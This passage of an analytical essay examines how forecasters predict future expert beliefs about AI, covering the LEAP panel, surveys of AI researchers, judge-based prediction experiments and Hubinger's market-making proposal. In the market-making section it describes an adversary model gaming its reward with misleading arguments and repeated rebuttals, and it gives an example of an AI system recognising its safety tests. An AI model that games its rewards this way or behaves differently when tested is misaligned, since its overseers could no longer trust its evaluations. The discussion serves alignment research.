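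But people who get both might also move further because their peers understood the result better than they did. To check for this, organisers could show everyone the same written argument and randomly attribute it to a superforecaster or an alignment researcher, without saying what the writer concluded. If the label changed people's responses, that would show they were judging the source as well as the argument. It would not prove conformity, since some sources are more reliable than others, so organisers should run the test on questions that resolve within months and check whether following one's own side makes forecasts more accurate.

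More simply, a survey in 2030 could ask each expert privately what changed her mind, when, and whether she had already heard her colleagues' views. If forty experts cite the same test result, their answers are forty judgments of one result. Those judgments are still useful, because experts can catch each other's errors in interpreting it, but they are much weaker evidence than forty separate findings.

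Participants in the 2023 project could also have said what they would believe if their peers changed their minds but they themselves had read everything their peers had read and found it unconvincing. Gus's comment suggests that some would want to know the reasons before changing their own views. Someone who would still change their view a lot is either relying on their peers' judgment or following the group, and asking why could help show which.

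### Why so little hangs on events before 2030

Even the best shared crux is expected to remove only about a twentieth of the middle pair's disagreement. Some individuals found more informative questions. The median participant's own best crux was worth 5.3% of the maximum in the concerned group and 9.5% among sceptics. These figures are probably somewhat too high, because picking each person's best score from more than 30 rough estimates favours estimates that are too high by chance.

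One reason for the low numbers is that a sceptic whose forecast is 0.1% can coherently give at most a 10% chance to an event that would raise it to 1%. One sceptic noticed a similar problem in their own forecast. They thought there was about a 50% chance that events in the next seven years would change it, almost certainly upwards, so they concluded that "maybe that means my forecast is too low" and immediately raised it tenfold.

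The groups also disagreed mainly about what would happen after 2030. Both thought AI would very likely outperform humans on more than 95% of economically relevant cognitive tasks by 2100, with a median probability of 90% for the sceptics and 88% for the concerned group. But the concerned group's median date for AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. The table gives the median chance in each period that AI would cause extinction, the loss of half the population or very low human well-being.

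| Period | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 7.6% | 35% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 12% | 3% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 20% | 1% |

Over the whole thousand years, the sceptics put the chance of such an outcome at 30% and the concerned group at 40%. Much of their disagreement about this century is therefore about timing. A few quiet years before 2030 would fit both the sceptics' view and the view that the danger begins in the 2040s.

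The two sides disagreed more fundamentally about what counts as evidence. Sceptics distrusted long theoretical arguments and expected the world to change slowly, as it usually has. Concerned participants thought past rates of change were a poor guide to a technology that might outthink humans. Events by 2030 may not settle this disagreement, because each side can interpret them in its own way.

The project might have missed better cruxes. Participants also didn't say how they would react if several surprising events happened together, which could change their beliefs much more than any single event. Their conditional forecasts were also unstable. In ten-minute answers, the median concerned participant said two escalating AI disasters would raise their credence to 37%. When concerned participants spent about an hour on a nearly identical question, their median answer was 17%, below their starting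 credence.

If participants react as they predicted, the two groups will still be more than 20 points apart in a 2030 survey, whatever the evaluator concludes about autonomous abilities. A forecast of expert belief in 2030 will therefore depend mostly on which experts the organisers ask. Even a large shift in one group would need careful interpretation, since it could reflect many discoveries or one discovery that spread among colleagues.

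The same events may be more useful to someone who hasn't taken a side. Suppose an outsider gives equal weight to Blake's and Yael's views, which gives an overall credence of 11.6%. If an evaluator finds the dangerous abilities, the outsider should trust Yael more, because she gave that finding about twice the probability Blake did. The outsider's credence then rises to 20.7%. Without the finding, it falls to 8.8%. Relative to the starting credence, this is a larger change than either Blake or Yael expects to make.

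This calculation assumes that whoever was right about 2030 is more likely to be right about 2100. Rosenberg and colleagues leave open whether that is true. In the 2022 tournament, participants' accuracy on short-run questions was almost unrelated to how worried they were about the long run.

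## Predicting a future survey of experts: the LEAP scenario question

Participants in the 2023 project imagined how other forecasters would answer a survey in 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute now runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), whose members forecast what the panel itself will say in 2030. The institute started LEAP in June 2025 and surveys its members about once a month.

### Who is on the panel

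Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, report on the first three surveys, which they call waves. In all, 339 experts completed at least one: 119 who work on AI policy, 76 computer scientists, 76 from the AI industry and 68 economists. Sixty superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public answer the same questions.

Each survey wave has five or six questions. Experts earn $2,000 a year if they complete every survey, and the median expert spends 44 minutes on each. The median superforecaster earns half as much and spends 90 minutes. Panelists also explain their forecasts in writing, and the best explanations win prizes.

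People who agree to answer monthly questions about AI may not be typical of their fields. Of the experts who took part, 28% had ties to effective altruism, compared with 14% of those the institute invited. Only 8% worked at a leading AI laboratory, compared with 18% of those invited. The institute gives extra weight to under-represented groups and finds that this barely changes the results. But weighting can't help if the economists who accept hold different opinions from similar economists who decline.

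### A question about a vote

One question in the first wave describes three states AI might reach by the end of 2030. The table gives some of the details.

| | Slow progress | Moderate progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | AI rarely finds new solutions to hard problems | Fast advances, but no revolutions | Years of research take days, weeks or months |
| Freelance software work | AI can do about half of 8-hour jobs | AI can do almost all jobs of up to five days | No human freelancer can do better than AI |
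| Novels | Need heavy rewriting | Publishable after normal editing | Good enough for a Pulitzer Prize |
| Household robots | Load dishwashers in some modern homes, slowly | Do so in any American home at human speed | Work in any home in the world and fix the plumbing |

The scenarios describe what AI can do at no more than the cost of a human professional, regardless of how many people use it. No measurement could establish which scenario fits best, so the institute will ask the panel to choose one in December 2030. In 2025, panelists predicted what percentage of the panel would choose each scenario. The average expert predicted 28% for "slow" and 23% for "rapid", which leaves 49% for "moderate".

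Murphy and colleagues first reported these averages as probabilities. In the November 2025 version of their report, they wrote that the average expert saw a 23% chance that the rapid scenario would come closest to reality. Yarrow Bouchard, a reader of the report, objected that month that the panelists had predicted shares of a vote. Similarly, a candidate forecast to win 55% of the vote doesn't have a 55% chance of winning, because a lead that large may make victory almost certain.

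One of the report's authors at first defended the wording, arguing that the panel's collective judgment stood in for a fact that nobody can measure directly. Another reader, who writes as titotal, then took up the argument with Murphy and Karger. By 2 December the institute had corrected the report to state that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose "rapid".

The correction can't fix the answers themselves, because some panelists probably misread the question too. One superforecaster on the panel said he had. The question was about three pages long, and its instructions were to select the scenario that "you feel best represents your views", which sounds like a request for the panelists' own opinions. The 23% therefore probably mixes predicted vote shares with personal probabilities, in unknown proportions.

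Karger still saw advantages in asking about the vote. Organisers can score the answers, and if a panelist will call progress rapid whatever happens, his prediction of what the others will say may be more useful than his own view. These are fair reasons to ask about the group, but a predicted vote share is weak evidence of what the forecaster expects from AI.

### Two forecasters with the same answer

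Suppose Lena and Marcus both predict that 30% of panelists will choose "rapid". Lena gives the rapid scenario only a 2% chance. She thinks AI will probably end up between the moderate and rapid descriptions, and that 29% of panelists would then choose "rapid" anyway. If the rapid scenario happens, she expects 80% to choose it. Her expected share is 0.98 × 29% + 0.02 × 80%, or 30%.

Marcus gives the rapid scenario a 50% chance, but he thinks experts will be slow to admit that it has happened. He expects 56% of them to choose "rapid" if it happens and 4% if it doesn't. His expected share is 0.50 × 56% + 0.50 × 4%, which is also 30%.

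In general, let *r* be a forecaster's credence in the rapid scenario, *h* the share of panelists she expects to choose it if it comes about, and *f* the share she expects to choose it if it doesn't. Her expected vote share is

*v* = *rh* + (1 − *r*)*f*

and her credence is therefore

*r* = (*v* − *f*) / (*h* − *f*)

If *v* is 23%, the credence is 21% when *h* is 90% and *f* is 5%. It is 4% when *h* is 90% and *f* is 20%, and 38% when *h* is 60% and *f* is zero. Nobody asked the panelists for *h* and *f*, so the published average is compatible with any of these credences.

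An expected vote share is the probability that a panelist picked at random in 2030 will choose "rapid". It matches the forecaster's own credence in "rapid" only if she expects the panel to be unanimous and correct, or expects panelists to wrongly choose "rapid" as often as they wrongly reject it.

Panelists may also have disagreed about which number to report. LEAP scores single-number estimates by squared error, which rewards reporting the average of the possible vote shares. If Marcus's credence were 49%, that average would still be about 30%, but the most likely vote share would be 4%. A panelist who reported 4% for that reason would have looked like a confident sceptic.

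### How to ask about a later survey

Organisers could ask for the chance that more than half of the panel will choose "rapid". Lena would say 2% and Marcus 50%, so their disagreement would be obvious.

The Forecasting Research Institute used this form in its eighth wave, in April and May 2026. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes the question, which was how likely it is that, before 2100, more than half of LEAP panelists will agree that artificial general intelligence exists. To qualify, a system must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, and cost no more than five times as much as human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that a majority will agree by then. Assuming this happens, the median expert gave a 25% chance that it happens by 2039, 50% by 2050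 and 75% by 2065.

The wording was better, but the institute again left the panel out of its heading for the result, saying that most experts expect AGI before 2100, with a median date of 2050. That date is also conditional on the panel agreeing at some point. Someone who gave the median answers would put the chance of agreement by 2050 at only 40% (0.80 × 0.50), and the chance would not reach 50% until about 2057.

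A majority question can also be too sensitive to the threshold. If Marcus expected 49% of panelists, instead of 56%, to recognise the rapid scenario, his answer would drop from 50% to zero, though his view of AI would be the same. Asking for a full distribution avoids this. LEAP already asks for the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles on other questions. Lena would give 29% for all three, while Marcus's answers would run from 4% to 56%.

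Organisers who want to know what a forecaster thinks about AI should also ask her directly, as the institute did in its 2022 tournament. titotal suggested adding a question about what share of the panel would choose each scenario if it came about. The answer would supply *h*, which organisers could use to distinguish a forecaster's doubts about AI from her doubts about the panel.

#### Who will vote, and for what reward

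A forecast of the panel's vote also depends on who is on the panel. The scenario question describes the panel as 40% computer scientists and 10% economists, but in the published figures for the first three waves, computer scientists make up 22% and economists 20%. The institute reserves the right to recruit a new panel with the proportions in the question if the membership changes significantly. It may need to, because it planned LEAP as a three-year project with surveys through 2028.

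Suppose half of the computer scientists and 30% of everyone else choose "rapid" in 2030. The total is 38% with the proportions in the question and 34% with those in the published figures. This gap is small, and Murphy and colleagues found that the four groups of experts gave similar forecasts. The difference could still decide a question about a majority if the vote were close. Changes within the groups could matter more, for example if people who lose interest in AI leave the panel and newcomers join because they are excited about it.

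The remedy is to publish in advance a list of voters and the rules for replacing those who leave and for weighting answers. Organisers could also report separately how the original members voted. This is harder for the AGI question, which is about what panelists will agree on at any time before 2100. Few of today's members will be alive by the end of that period, and there will be no panel if AI causes human extinction.

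Forecasters in 2025 also had to predict the vote without knowing how voters would be rewarded. The institute intends to give panelists an incentive to vote truthfully in 2030 but had not chosen a method when it asked the question. Reciprocal scoring is one candidate. The method could affect the vote. Suppose 55% of panelists privately favour "moderate" and 45% favour "rapid". If the institute paid them for choosing the same scenario as most other panelists, nearly all might choose "moderate".

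Bouchard also pointed out that even the slow scenario includes robots that load dishwashers and AI that can do half of all day-long freelance software jobs. Someone who expects less than that has no separate option, and the label "slow" may lead others to treat a lot of progress as the minimum. One of the report's authors replied that panelists choose the best match, so "slow" also covers anything below it, and added that some respondents thought the slow scenario had already happened. If panelists disagree that much about the present, the 2030 vote may partly reflect how they read the scenario descriptions.

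### How far expert opinion has moved

A forecast of the 2030 vote is more useful if opinion changes in response to evidence than if it drifts for other reasons. The longest series of comparable surveys comes from AI Impacts, a research group that surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the questions have stayed almost identical. The group had not yet published the 2024 results when it wrote the *FAQ*.

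The surveys ask when unaided machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. In the first round, the combined forecast gave a 50% chance of this by 2061, and six years later, in 2022, the date was still 2060. By the autumn 2023 survey, 14 months later, it had dropped by 13 years to 2047, VentureBeat reported. ChatGPT was released between those last two surveys.

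The researchers' answers depend even more on the wording than on the year. The surveys also ask when machines will be able to take over every occupation, which sounds like nearly the same question. In 2023, the 50% date for occupations was 2116, which was 48 years earlier than in the 2022 survey but still 69 years later than the date for tasks. Anyone predicting the next survey therefore has to predict the answer to a particular question, because the surveys don't produce a single expert date.

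A change in who answered could also explain part of the shift. In 2023, AI Impacts began inviting researchers who had published at any of six venues instead of two, and the number of respondents rose from 738 to 2,778. The wider group gave similar answers about existential risk, which makes this explanation less likely.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, describes a consistent shift towards earlier dates. But the dates it cites move from about the middle of the century, in an older survey by Müller and Bostrom, to 2061 and then back to 2047. The surveys also questioned different people. The review suggests LEAP as a partial solution because it questions the same panel repeatedly, which shows how individuals change their minds.

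LEAP's first such comparison covers nine months. In the summer of 2025 and again in Wave 8, panelists rated the impact they expected AI to have by 2040 on a scale devised by the writer Nate Silver. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, level 8 a technology of the century, such as electricity, and level 9 a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture. Among panelists who answered both times, the average expected level rose as follows.

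| Group | Summer 2025 | Spring 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

The gap between experts and superforecasters fell from 0.36 to 0.17. Months of paid argument in the 2022 tournament had barely changed either group's views, so nine months of news seem to have done more than debate to bring views closer. However, most individuals changed little. The Forecasting Research Institute found that 74% ended within one level of their earlier answer, while 15% moved up by more than one level and 11% moved down by more than one.

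### Testing whether people update coherently

Steady movement in one direction looks suspicious, since a coherent person's credence should equal the average credence she expects to hold later. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith applied this to himself in a 2023 essay, *Predictable updating about AI risk*. New AI systems had made him more worried, even though he had already expected AI to become about that capable. He concluded that people who expect to be more frightened once they see powerful AI should be more worried now.

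The rule applies to probabilities, but not to median dates like those in the AI Impacts surveys. Suppose someone thinks AGI has a 3% chance of arriving each year. Until AGI arrives, her median date is always about 23 years away, so it is 2049 if she answers in 2026 and 2059 if she answers in 2036. She can foresee this change and still be coherent. To test for coherence, organisers need to ask repeatedly for credences in a fixed claim, such as "AGI will exist by 2040".

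Augenblick and Rabin's result, that expected movement equals the expected reduction in uncertainty, provides such a test. If a person's credence goes from *p* to *q*, subtracting the reduction from the movement leaves

(*q* − *p*)(1 − 2*p*)

A coherent person expects *q* − *p* to average zero, whatever *p* is, so she expects this difference to average zero too. Adding up the differences over many changes and questions shows whether her beliefs move too much or too little for what she learns.

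Suppose an expert's credence rises from 20% to 30% and falls back to 20%, then does the same again. Each of the four changes has a squared size of 0.01, so the total movement is 0.04. Her uncertainty is the same at the end as at the beginning, so the excess is also 0.04. A coherent person could have one such history, because evidence sometimes points one way and then the other. But if her credences on dozens of unrelated questions behaved like this, she would probably be overreacting to news.

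The test suits questions about 2100 because organisers need only the credences to run it, not the answer. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes a ninth wave that asked about the chance of a catastrophe killing more than 10% of the world's population, from any source and from AI in particular. If the panel answers those questions every year, researchers can start checking the movement of its beliefs long before 2100.

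But a person can pass the test and still be badly wrong. For example, someone whose credence stays at 1% shows no movement and no reduction in uncertainty, so her excess movement is zero.

Careless answers can also look like overreaction. If someone's real credence stays at 20% but her reports are randomly off by about five percentage points, every new survey adds about 0.005 to the measured movement without reducing her uncertainty. This could be a serious problem for long-range questions. When the superforecasters in the conditional-trees study rated the same cruxes twice, their two sets of ratings for 2030 were almost uncorrelated.

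LEAP's results so far aren't enough to tell whether its panelists update coherently. The average probability the experts gave to AI being at least a technology of the millennium by 2040 rose from 32% to 35%, but a coherent group's average could easily rise by three points after surprising news. All the panelists also lived through the same nine months, so their changes of mind count as little more than one observation. To test coherence, researchers need results from several years and many subjects, including some where AI does worse than people expected.

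#### Forecasting next year's answer

A more direct test would be to pay people for predicting where a panel's forecast will stand later. LEAP has some questions of this general kind. They include the scenario question, as well as questions about what share of panelists will agree in 2030 that AI has particular weaknesses, such as shallow reasoning, and what share will say that particular obstacles slowed its adoption. These are about votes on AI's past performance, and the institute can't score any of them until the end of 2030.

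A question about the panel's next forecast could resolve within a year. In the summer of 2025, organisers could have published the experts' average of 7.86 on the technology scale and asked forecasters to predict the same experts' average the following spring. A forecaster who predicted no change would have been off by 0.20, with a squared error of 0.04. One who predicted 8.16 would have had a squared error of 0.01.

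For a forecaster with no extra information, the natural benchmark is to predict no change in the survey result, as it is with a single coherent expert. If some forecasters regularly beat this benchmark across many questions, either they know things the experts don't or the experts update in predictable ways. In both cases, the forecasts would contain information that today's survey lacks. If nobody could beat the benchmark even over a year, there would be less reason to pay for forecasts of what experts will believe in 2035.

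### What happened in mathematics

Some of LEAP's ordinary forecasts can already be compared with events. In the second wave, in August and September 2025, experts estimated the chance that AI would solve or substantially help to solve a Millennium Prize Problem. The Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for each of these seven problems in 2000, and mathematicians had solved only one. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025), the median forecast was 10% by the end of 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. For 2030, a quarter of the experts said 50% or more, and another quarter said 10% or less.

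On 8 September 2026, less than a year after the survey closed, OpenAI announced a solution to the problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reports that the equations can sometimes "blow up". Daily Baltic's *AI helps tackle Millennium Prize problems, but prizes remain unclaimed* (2026) reports that about 10,000 AI agents worked on the problem for 88 hours. On 20 November, the mathematician Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, made with the help of AI and checked by computer.

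If the median expert's 10% was spread evenly over the period to the end of 2027, the chance of a solution in the first year was between 4% and 5%. Events that unlikely do happen, so this one miss is weak evidence about the experts' judgment. They also forecast AI's best score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard problems whose answers a computer can check. In April 2025 the best system had solved 19% of the problems in the three easier tiers. The median expert expected 55% by the end of 2027 and 75% by the end of 2030.

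Murphy and colleagues report that Google's Gemini 2.5 reached 29% in August 2025, close to the 31% that the median expert expected by the end of that year. The proofs of 2026 are only indirect evidence that the later forecasts were too low, because solving a famous problem doesn't show what share of the benchmark a system can solve. They are clearer evidence against the reasoning of several second-wave panelists, who doubted that AI could solve a Millennium problem because it scored below 10% on FrontierMath's fourth tier, whose problems take experts weeks or months.

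Participants in the 2022 tournament had also underestimated AI's progress in mathematics. A forecaster who noticed that pattern in 2025 might have bet that the panel would soon have to raise its forecasts. The panel's more recent forecasts on software look closer to actual progress. In Wave 8, the median expert predicted that by the end of 2026 the best model would complete, with 80% reliability, tasks that take a person 3.4 hours. Anthropic's Mythos had reached 3.1 hours by 8 May, before the survey closed.

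#### A solved problem and an unresolved question

The Millennium question resolves as "yes" if credible reports from the Clay institute establish that AI found a solution, or that people found one with substantial help from AI. In its *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026), the institute responded to the announcement about the Riemann hypothesis. It called the proof historic but is withholding the prize, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Clay Institute says Anthropic's Riemann proof is historic but withholds $1 million* (2026). Under its rules, mathematicians must also understand a proof, and the proof must gain broad acceptance.

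LEAP's criteria don't require a prize, so its organisers could reasonably count the institute's statement as a report that someone has found a solution. They could also wait for further reports. A forecast of 10% by 2027 will get a Brier score of 0.81 if the answer is "yes", or 0.01 if the reports they need don't arrive by the end of 2027.

Some panelists pointed out in 2025 that at least two years must pass between the publication of a solution and the award, and that the gap was more than seven years for the one earlier prize. They therefore considered a "yes" by 2027 or 2030 almost impossible, whatever AI could do. A panelist who doubted AI's mathematical ability and one who doubted that the Clay institute would act quickly could both have answered 5%, and only their written explanations would show the difference.

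The proofs are also relevant to the scenario vote in 2030. In the slow scenario, AI rarely finds new solutions to difficult problems, and people make almost all the genuine scientific breakthroughs. That part of the description already looks out of date in mathematics, though the parts about novels and household robots may not be. Panelists will have to decide how much weight to give each part, because the question includes no guidance on this.

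## Predicting what one expert will conclude

Forecasters who predict LEAP's 2030 vote have to guess who will be on the panel and how hundreds of people will read a question. Organisers can avoid some of this guesswork by naming one person as the judge. Forecasters then predict what she will conclude, and she settles the question by giving her opinion.

### Trading on a judge's credence

In a belief-shift market, a share pays $1 times the judge's credence on a set date. Suppose a judge puts the risk of an AI catastrophe at 20%, and a trader buys a share for $0.20. If the judge's credence is 35% on the settlement date, the trader receives $0.35 and earns $0.15. If it is 10%, the trader loses $0.10. The price should settle near the average credence that traders expect the judge to report. If shares sell for $0.26 while the judge still says 20%, traders think she has missed something, or that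 someone is about to persuade her.

Because the judge is outside the market, traders can change the payout only by changing her mind, whereas in a self-resolving market they can change it just by trading. Someone with unpublished evidence could buy 1,000 shares for $200, show the judge the evidence and collect $350 if her credence rises to 35%. The market therefore rewards people for finding out things the judge would want to know. But the trader would make the same $150 profit by persuading her with a false argument.

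Other traders have some reason to expose a false argument. One who spots the flaw can bet on a fall while the price is at $0.35, publish a rebuttal and profit when the judge's estimate returns to 20%. Rebuttals take time, so a dishonest trader does best to publish just before the deadline. Organisers could stop accepting new arguments a few weeks before the deadline and allow only rebuttals after that.

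A judge also has limited time. Organisers can ask for forecasts of her verdict on many questions, then pick a few at random for her to study. Forecasters don't know which ones she will judge, so they have reason to work on all of them. But if she judges one question in ten, the organisers must pay ten times as much for each judged question to keep the expected reward the same.

### A researcher's verdicts on economic history

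In 2019, the team behind the prediction site Foretold tried a version of this that paid forecasters for accurate predictions instead of having them trade shares. The judge was Elizabeth Van Nostrand, an independent researcher known for blog posts that check claims in books. She chose ten claims from *The Unbound Prometheus*, a history of industrialisation in Western Europe. One was that pre-industrial Britain had a legal climate more favourable to industry than continental Europe did.

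Van Nostrand spent three minutes on each of ten claims and recorded a first estimate for each. Forecasters then predicted what she would say after researching each claim for about 45 minutes. The organisers drew eight of the claims at random, and she spent six hours researching them. One group of 19 forecasters came mainly from effective altruism events and forecasting sites. A second group, tested later, were people who do small paid tasks online.

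The first group's average forecast scored about as well as giving a 70% chance to an event that then happens. Van Nostrand's own three-minute estimates and the online workers' forecasts both scored about as badly as giving such an event a 5% chance. Comparing the two groups is not quite fair, because the online workers put in less effort and didn't know who the judge was.

Part of the first group's advantage over Van Nostrand's quick estimates may have come from expressing more uncertainty. The organisers used a version of the logarithmic score, which penalises overconfidence heavily, so widening an estimate that is too narrow can improve the score a lot. Most of the improvement came from the first two forecasts on each claim. Averaging a few forecasts may have already widened the estimate enough, but the first person to answer was often one of the best forecasters, which could also explain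 the early improvement.

The organisers estimated that the first group cost 20% more than asking Van Nostrand directly and produced about 72% as much information per dollar. These figures imply that the forecasts supplied about 86% of the information her research did. A smaller group might have been much cheaper, since later forecasts added little.

The forecasters may also have influenced the verdicts they were predicting, because they affected which evidence Van Nostrand read. Before she judged a claim, she read their sources and models, though the organisers had removed their probabilities and general opinions. She changed none of her answers when she later saw the full forecasts.

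The experiment also couldn't show whether her verdicts were correct. Her answers were highly consistent when she spent three more hours on each of two claims and reconsidered the others a week later, but she could have been consistently wrong. The organisers suggested using claims with known answers next time and not showing her the forecasters' comments. They also suggested asking forecasters for their own beliefs, since someone who predicts her well and still disagrees with her may know something she doesn't.

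Forecasters can also score well on average and still make the errors that matter most. The organisers gave the example of a venture capitalist who hires forecasters to predict which start-ups she would back. If they predict "no" for every start-up, they may be right 99 times out of 100 but miss the investment that makes most of her money.

### Trying to change Rohin Shah's mind

Ought, a research group that had studied in 2018 how to predict people's deliberate judgments from their quick ones, ran a smaller test in July 2020. Entrants tried to change a forecast by Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher then at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, and to predict his final forecast.

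The question was when most leading AGI researchers would agree with safety concerns. Shah had to imagine talking every year to the 1,000 best-paid AI researchers in industry and the 1,000 most cited in academia. Of those whose work related to AGI, he would estimate the share who understood the main safety concerns and thought that at least one must be solved before anyone builds superintelligent AGI. He forecast when this share would reach half, and the entrants tried to predict his forecast.

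Shah spent about 30 minutes on his first forecast and planned to spend two to five hours on the revision. Ought offered $200 for the entry closest to his final forecast and another $200 for a comment that changed his thinking. For the second prize, Shah rated every comment from 0 to 5, and Ought drew the winner in a lottery where a comment rated 5 was five times as likely to win as one rated 1.

Shah's forecast changed mostly at its two ends. His probability that a majority already agreed rose from 0.1% to 3%, and his probability that this would happen only after 2100 or never rose from 35% to 40%. The first change partly corrected a slip. When an entrant questioned the 0.1%, Shah replied that he had thought he meant 1% and agreed that 0.1% was far too confident.

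The slip mattered for the prize because Ought measured closeness by the KL divergence, which is how much worse a prediction would score on average than Shah's final forecast, under the logarithmic rule, if his final forecast were right. By this measure, noticing that the first figure was implausibly small helped an entrant more than correctly judging what Shah thought about the next century. Taking each figure alone, an entrant who left the first at 0.1% would lose 0.073, while one who left the second at 35% would lose only 0.005.

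Ethan Perez, who won the prediction prize, assumed that Shah wouldn't move far, then looked at how many comments pointed in each direction and how many upvotes they had, rather than working through every argument as Shah would. He quadrupled the probability for 2020–2022, raised it by 20% for the next ten years and by 15% for the eight after that, and cut it by 10% for everything later. Shah instead raised his probability for "after 2100 or never", but Perez still won because the other entrants had cut it even more.

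Ought didn't announce whether Perez's entry was closer to Shah's final forecast than Shah's first forecast was. That would have been the most useful comparison, since Shah could have kept his first forecast without anyone's help.

A single prize for the closest entry also doesn't work like a proper scoring rule. One entrant admitted to aiming for first place instead of the best expected accuracy, which can mean choosing an unusual forecast that will win alone if it is right. Another pointed out that people had a reason to enter as late as possible, after reading everyone else's comments and predictions. Paying all entrants by their scores would remove the reason to gamble, but they would still have a reason to wait.

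Shah's replies to the comments suggest that he responded to their content and not just their popularity. He hadn't considered that younger researchers might be more worried, or that researchers outside reinforcement learning, in which AI learns by trial and error, might be harder to convince. He found it hard to update on points he had already taken into account, and wrote that these would have been easier to use if the commenters had said what probability each point implied.

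Ought hoped that this kind of forecasting could eventually save experts' time. Shah would study one question in ten thoroughly, and for the other nine he would skim the main arguments and adopt the forecast that others predicted he would reach. One competition about one question can't show whether that would be better than keeping his first impressions.

### Will Nick Bostrom say that AGI exists?

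The 2022 tournament asked whether Bostrom would affirm that AGI exists, which requires a yes-or-no statement from him instead of a credence. Hadshar reports the median forecasts in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*

| Group | Forecasters | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 27–32 | 1% | 20.5% | 74.8% |
| All experts | 12–15 | 3% | 45.5% | 85% |
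| AI experts only | 5 | 9% | 46% | 87% |

The 9% that the Forecasting Research Institute compares with the superforecasters' 1% therefore comes from five AI experts. During the tournament, the spread of the superforecasters' answers to this question shrank by 42%, while the spread of the AI experts' answers roughly tripled. In a group of five, one person changing their answer could have caused that increase.

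Naming Bostrom saves organisers from defining AGI, but forecasters then have to guess his definition. In a survey after the tournament, the median superforecaster gave AGI only a 13% chance by 2070. The survey defined AGI as cheap AI that can fully replace human labour, or AI that transforms the world just as profoundly. Anyone who gave both this answer and a 20.5% chance that Bostrom would affirm AGI by 2050 would have to think there was at least a 7.5% chance that he would do so even though nothing would meet the survey's definition by 2070.

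That could be a reasonable view if Bostrom's standard is lower than the survey's. But about 30 superforecasters answered the tournament question and 78 answered the survey, so the figures partly reflect different people. The survey answers may also have been careless, since nobody was paid for accuracy. Hadshar points out that the superforecasters gave a 3.8% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in a single year by 2070, but only a 3% chance by 2100. The second probability should be at least as high as the first, because growth that happens by 2070 has also happened by 2100.

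A yes-or-no statement also leaves out how confident Bostrom is. In 2030 he might think there is a 60% chance that some system counts as AGI, and still decline to say that it does. Organisers could instead ask forecasters to predict the probability he would give. They would also need a rule for replacing him on questions about 2100, because he would be over 120 by then.

### Training a model to predict a final belief

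In these experiments, people predicted how a judge would respond to a few weeks of argument or a few hours of research. *AI safety via market making* (Hubinger, 2020) proposes training an AI model to predict what a person would believe after seeing every relevant argument. Shah similarly wanted to know what he would think if he had more evidence and knew more arguments.

The scheme uses two models, a predictor and an adversary. The predictor forecasts the person's final credence in a claim. The adversary then produces an argument, and its reward depends on how far the argument moves the forecast. They repeat this until the forecast stops changing, or for a fixed number of rounds. The person then reads all the arguments and gives her final credence. The training process scores each forecast against that credence, using the same cross-entropy formula as in self-resolving markets. After training,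 the developers discard the adversary and ask the predictor questions.

Suppose the claim is that a new AI system is safe to release. The predictor first forecasts that the person will end up 60% confident in the claim. The adversary presents good test results, and the forecast rises to 80%. The adversary then presents evidence that the system could recognise the tests, and the forecast falls to 50%. If nothing else moves the forecast and the person does end at 50%, the predictor should have forecast 50% from the start. With enough training, it will anticipate the second argument when given the first. The test results alone will then no longer move the forecast or earn the adversary any reward.

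This partly solves the problem of the trader with a false but convincing argument. In the ideal version, the predictor has already accounted for any rebuttal that would convince the person, so the trader profits from a false argument only if it would still convince her after she had heard everything else she could hear.

The adversary must also care only about the reward for its current argument. Otherwise it could present the test results, rebut them, and repeat, earning rewards for 110 points of movement while leaving the person at 50%. Hubinger worries about a related trick, in which the adversary releases information in tiny pieces to earn more over time. Katja Grace's earlier proposal, to pay a liar whenever her information changes your mind, had the same problem.

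#### When persuasion and truth come apart

The scheme never checks whether the claim is true. Hubinger accepts that it could settle on a false belief if the person finds false arguments more convincing than true ones. One of his remedies is to let the adversary question and inspect the version of itself that made the previous argument. If that version was lying, the adversary could expose the lie and earn a reward for moving the forecast back. This wouldn't help with an honest mistake, or with a true explanation that the person can't follow.

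The forecast might also never settle. Critics in the discussion of the proposal pointed out that the adversary may be able to move the person away from any answer, including the true one. For example, if she is estimating the average of a hundred numbers, the adversary could show her two of the largest and claim to have chosen them at random. If this shifts her estimate even slightly, the adversary has a reason to do it. Hubinger replied that a later argument could correct her, so the adversary should gain nothing from the trick once the predictor expects the correction. That works only if she has time to read the correction.

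A commenter on Hubinger's post compared the scheme with debate, in which two AI models argue in front of a human judge. Suppose a person can add only two numbers at a time and wants to know the total of 1,024 numbers. In a debate, one model can state the total and the sum of each half. Its opponent disputes one of those sums, the first model splits that half again, and after about ten rounds they reach a single sum that the person can check. In market making, the person would have to check about a thousand sums herself.

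Hubinger replied that she could accept the predictor's own answers for the smaller sums. If those answers were wrong, the adversary could profit by exposing them, starting with the simplest. The commenter agreed that this works for addition, where each step is clearly simpler than the one before. But on a question about AI risk, it often isn't clear which smaller questions would settle the larger one, and two unsupported answers could justify each other.

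Tests of the idea are at an early stage. Holmes's *Demonstration of AI Safety via Market Making* (2024) showed that freely available language models can play both roles, but it did not yet include the training meant to make the predictor accurate. *From Competition to Coordination* (2025) describes a related system in which language models trade until they reach a shared probability. That probability represents the models' collective belief, so the system predicts their conclusion rather than a person's.

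### How well AI models predict experts' verdicts

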